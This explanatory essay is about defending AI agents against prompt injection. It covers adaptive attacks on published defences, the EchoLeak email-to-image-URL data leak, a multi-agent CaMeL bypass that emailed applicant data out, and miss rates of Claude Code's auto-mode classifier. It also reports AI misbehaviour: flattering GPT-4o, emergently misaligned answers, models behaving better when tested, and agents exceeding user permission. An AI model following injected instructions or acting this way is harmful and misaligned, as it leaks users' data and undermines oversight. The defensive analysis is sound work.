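Developers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of these defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but they typically used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automatic searches. The new tests used attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power.

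The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The four below had different approaches.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen incoming text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

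Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The defences had learned or anticipated those attacks, so the low rates were weak evidence of how well they would resist new ones. The screening models still have some use, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition against the defences. On a selected group of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automatic search. A developer who tests only with automatic attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people can find, although this result compares a crowd with one program and does not show that a typical person would beat the program.

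The researchers deliberately gave the attackers large budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A real criminal might give up sooner. Kernel defences also fail against determined attackers, as kernelCTF has shown. For both kernels and neural networks, a defence should get credit only after capable people who know how it works have tried to defeat it.

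### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that accompany a new model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for vulnerability to prompt injection before releasing it in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from a Gray Swan benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

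| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

These figures come from a company comparing its own product with its competitors'. Gray Swan later published its own tracker, which it says it funds and controls independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public, failed 94.3% of the time. The tracker supports Anthropic's claim of a low rate, although Gray Swan supplied both tests.

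Government institutes have helped to run and judge contests but have published few separate rates. Staff of the UK and US institutes also co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), an account of a later public contest on hidden instructions, with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The rate at which attacks succeed can differ more between settings for one model than between models from different developers. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt for an adaptive attacker in a programming environment, and 2.09% with safeguards. The tests were different, so these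 figures do not show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 when programming.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios where it acted as an agent using a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might use, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Even that limit is optimistic, because attackers don't choose at random.

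### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds in 1% of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stranger who emailed Ana one attempt a day would probably succeed within four months.

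Comparing the formula with published rates shows that real attempts are not independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. These come from an earlier Gray Swan test, so they should not be compared with those for Opus 5.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
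| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts in half of all situations and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43% of situations, not the 63% the formula predicts. The rate for one attempt therefore predicts the rate for 100 poorly, so testers have to measure both. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the formula predicts.

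Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. If a criminal sends one email to 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, 20 will do so on average. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because copies of the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way.

Some kernel exploits also work only some of the time. But once Ravi's length check is in the webcam driver, a 65-byte request fails every time, and the attacker has to find another flaw. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did not come from a check like this, and someone with enough attempts can still succeed with the same kind of attack.

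### How far cheap testing helps

A good reply to these doubts is that models are much easier to test than people, whom companies already trust with email and salary records. An employee who falls for a fake email in one test will be more careful in the next, whereas testers can return a model to the same starting point for every attempt. They can run thousands of attempts overnight and measure the model's chance of being deceived to a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can do for an employee. The result also applies to every copy with the same weights, instructions and tools.

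Testing is also becoming more automated. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, so that the company can find weaknesses before release without relying on large numbers of people. Measured rates of successful attacks have also fallen. On the same benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts dropped by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

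The reply is strongest for ordinary mistakes and for attackers who reuse known methods, because past tests resemble what the model will meet. It is weaker for an attacker who studies a particular model. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that those tests could hardly measure further improvement. In Anthropic's comparison that month, which used a harder test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still had a 20% failure rate within 15 attempts.

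Some language models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in use. This problem is rare with kernels, because a kernel would need code to detect the test, and a reviewer could find that code. The closest equivalent is a timing flaw that disappears when KASAN slows the kernel down.

Even with a reliable estimate of how often attacks succeed, the risk also depends on the number of attacks and the damage each could do. If Ana's assistant reads 1,000 hostile emails a year and follows the instructions in 0.2% of them, her employer should expect about two successful attacks a year. That may be acceptable if the assistant can only rearrange her calendar, but not if it can send out the company's salary records.

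## Repairing a neural network, and where designers place it

Suppose testers find that Ana's assistant forwards her salary records whenever an email phrases the instruction a certain way. Ravi could repair the webcam driver by adding a length check, but the assistant's developers have no faulty line to correct. They have four main options.

| Repair | What the developers do | What remains unproved |
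|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train the model on examples of the attack with the right response | That it resists other wordings, and that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged |
| Editing weights | Calculate a change to a few tables of weights that alters one association | That related answers now agree and unrelated ones are unaffected |
| Filter | Screen the model's input or output with rules or a second model | That attackers cannot get past the filter, since the model keeps its fault |
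| Rollback | Restore an earlier version of the weights | That the earlier version lacks the fault, or has no others |

A repaired neural network is easier to deliver than a repaired kernel. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for every customer within about a day, while kernel fixes can take months to reach phones. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

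### How a small change spreads

The mathematics of editing shows why it is hard to change just one thing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a table of weights *W* as a memory. Activations *k*, which represent a subject such as Paris, go in, and activations that represent a fact about it come out. The simplest way to make *W* return a new fact *v* for *k* is

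*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

For any other input *q*, the output becomes

*W*′*q* = *Wq* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*)

The edit does not affect *q* only if *k* · *q* is zero, meaning the two directions are at right angles. Suppose *k* = (1, 0) represents Paris and *q* = (0.6, 0.8) represents Lyon. Then *k* · *q* is 0.6, and 60% of the change intended for Paris also applies to Lyon. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons cannot keep them all at right angles. Meng and colleagues' method uses statistics about typical inputs to reduce this interference, but it cannot remove all of it.

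An edit can also change too little. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 5,000 edits and found that models often failed to update facts that followed from the new one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single edit could ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. They later traced these collapses to a correctable inconsistency in how the method computed *k*.

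Further training can have effects that are even harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

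This experiment used bad examples on purpose, so it is weak evidence that well-meant repairs usually do such damage. In a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effects of training can also spread in a helpful way. They largely restored such a model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that combined several intended improvements, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and users in a small trial had liked the result. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI changed the model's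 standing instructions on April 27 and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. Rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault, but it would not cure prompt injection, to which every earlier version is also vulnerable.

### Ten repairs by automated researchers

The best evidence that developers can repair specific faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues worked on ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in openly available models with 2 to 7 billion weights. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same research programme that reduced several faults with little human help.

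For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a better way to train the model. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five tests of the fault. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. The agents had no access to one further test, and in all ten cases the leading method improved on the original model in that test too. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Narrow training can therefore generalise in the way developers want.

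The check for side effects was much less demanding. The researchers tested general knowledge with 300 questions, mathematics with 200 problems, and the ability to follow exact instructions, such as those about format, with 200 requests. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the repaired model's score lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before a method failed.

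Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass Chen and colleagues' check, which they acknowledge rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. In its summary of the work, Anthropic nevertheless claims improvements "without degrading capabilities". If the repairs had no effect on instruction-following, and a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten falls in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The ten cases are not fully independent, since some share an original model, but the pattern suggests that the repairs made instruction-following worse.

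The three tests also could not detect whether repairing one fault had made another worse. Chen and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, in which an agent had to address all ten faults together without significantly worsening any of them. The repaired version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. A developer can therefore check for known side effects, but has to measure each one.

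Kernel fixes have side effects too, as shown by the dispute over whether the Dirty Frag fix activated Fragnesia. But a kernel developer can list the functions that use the changed code and review them, whereas further training of a neural network changes weights that potentially every answer depends on.

### Few public records of model faults

Researchers could calculate how long Linux flaws last because the source history and CVE entries are public. No comparable record exists for language models, although the CVE catalogue covers products built on them. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work.

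An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would send the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers and reported that the flaw had affected no customers.

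The entry lists Copilot as the affected product, not the weights of the model inside it. Weights seldom get their own CVE number, partly because it is unclear what would count as a flaw. If a model follows 2% of hostile instructions, that might be one vulnerability, thousands of them, or an ordinary property of language models. It is also unclear when such an entry could be marked as fixed, since a new version might only lower the rate to 1%.

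The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harm and near misses rather than flaws. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The database is useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred, but its totals depend on press coverage. An entry often doesn't identify the model version, the repair, or the input that caused the failure, and the database doesn't show how often the same system worked properly. It therefore cannot supply a failure rate or show how long a fault lasted.

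### Keeping the model outside the trusted base

Since nobody can be sure that a repair is complete, some designers assume that attackers will deceive the model, and they limit the damage with ordinary code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this approach in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares this kind of deception, called prompt injection, with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that should contain only data. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can process commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one series of tokens.

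He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends safeguards that do not use a language model, and accepts that language models may be unsuitable for some tasks if the remaining risk is too high. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While Ana's assistant reads a stranger's email, it should be unable to open her salary records, because the stranger cannot open them.

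*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build such limits into an agent. Suppose Ana wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A program can give each of her files to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file could cause a wrong "yes" and be sent to the accounts department, but it cannot make the assistant send anything else. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so all six designs restrict what the agent can do.

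The most general of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a description of CaMeL as treating language models as "fundamentally untrusted components". Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send a summary of yesterday's meeting to the colleague named in the notes.

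1. A "privileged" model receives Ana's request but none of her files. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, find the colleague's address, summarise the notes and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program. It stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model finds the address and writes the summary. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes cannot make it send anything.
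4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels. If hidden text has replaced the colleague's address with a stranger's, the policy can reject the message because the stranger may not read the notes.

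Text in the notes can never add a step to the program. It can still corrupt the summary, and the address check is only as good as its policy. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the labels and the policies, all of which people can review and test like other code. It also depends on Ana's request being trustworthy, which it may not be if she has pasted in text from a website.

Developers can check more than CaMeL's original design did. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python, a language difficult to analyse without running it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) translate each program into a simplified model with a limited number of states and use a model checker to examine every path through it. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer, their system can check a plan before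 its first step runs and reject it if it omits the approval. CaMeL alone would detect the omission only when the program reached the disconnection.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, mainly because the privileged model must write the whole program before anyone knows what the files contain. If the notes are a scanned image, the program may fail.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Other researchers measured larger losses. In *AgentSys* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without protection and 30.0% with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, and in *Kairos* (2026) it completed fewer than half.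 All three papers propose rival defences, so the researchers had less reason to adapt CaMeL well to each test.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks shared among several agents. It reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. A filter can reduce completion just as much without offering any guarantee. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the screening model PIGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

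Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a case in which CaMeL's protection failed. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent's program then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

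Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this fault by changing the interpreter. An agent now sends instructions and data to another agent separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. In a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with the original version and never with the repaired one. The fault was in ordinary code, so the researchers could locate it and explain why the repair should also stop attacks they had not tried.

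### Letting a model approve actions

Other designers let a model decide what an agent may do. They argue that fixed rules are too coarse for general work and that people approve requests without reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But nearly half of active command-line users had also written standing permissions, and many of these allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything the user can.

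In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model replaces most of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code allows some actions, such as reading files and editing the current project, without consulting the classifier. The classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither can influence it directly. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders the flagged actions. The second check reduces false alarms but also lets through more of the actions that are dangerous.

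| Anthropic's tests of the classifier | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. A policy function in CaMeL could not settle this question either, because nobody has defined exactly what such a request permits.

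Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding an inattentive human reviewer would hardly have helped. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with something to lose.

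Tests with less obvious dangers may give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that varied how clearly the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's permission. The account is second-hand, and the test used an earlier model and deliberately difficult tasks. Some of the actions may also have been edits that never reach the classifier.

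The classifier is itself a model that needs repair. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that it missed, Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it protects. On new attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

The classifier is part of the trusted computing base by the usual definition, because a wrong approval can break the user's security policy. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

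The case for these modes is that agents take more actions than people can check, so something else has to check them. This resembles the argument from necessity for kernels, but people who want to run Windows programs need Windows, whereas users of Claude Code still have alternatives. They can confine the agent to an isolated machine, use a design like CaMeL for narrow tasks, or review the riskiest commands themselves, as Anthropic still recommends for important changes to systems in use. These alternatives take time or limit what the agent can do. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most active programmers adopted it first.

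For now, relying on a model to approve actions is therefore mostly a convenience. It could become a necessity if companies come to depend on agents for more work than their staff could review. The classifier would then be as hard to replace as a kernel, even if it still missed 17% of unauthorised actions.
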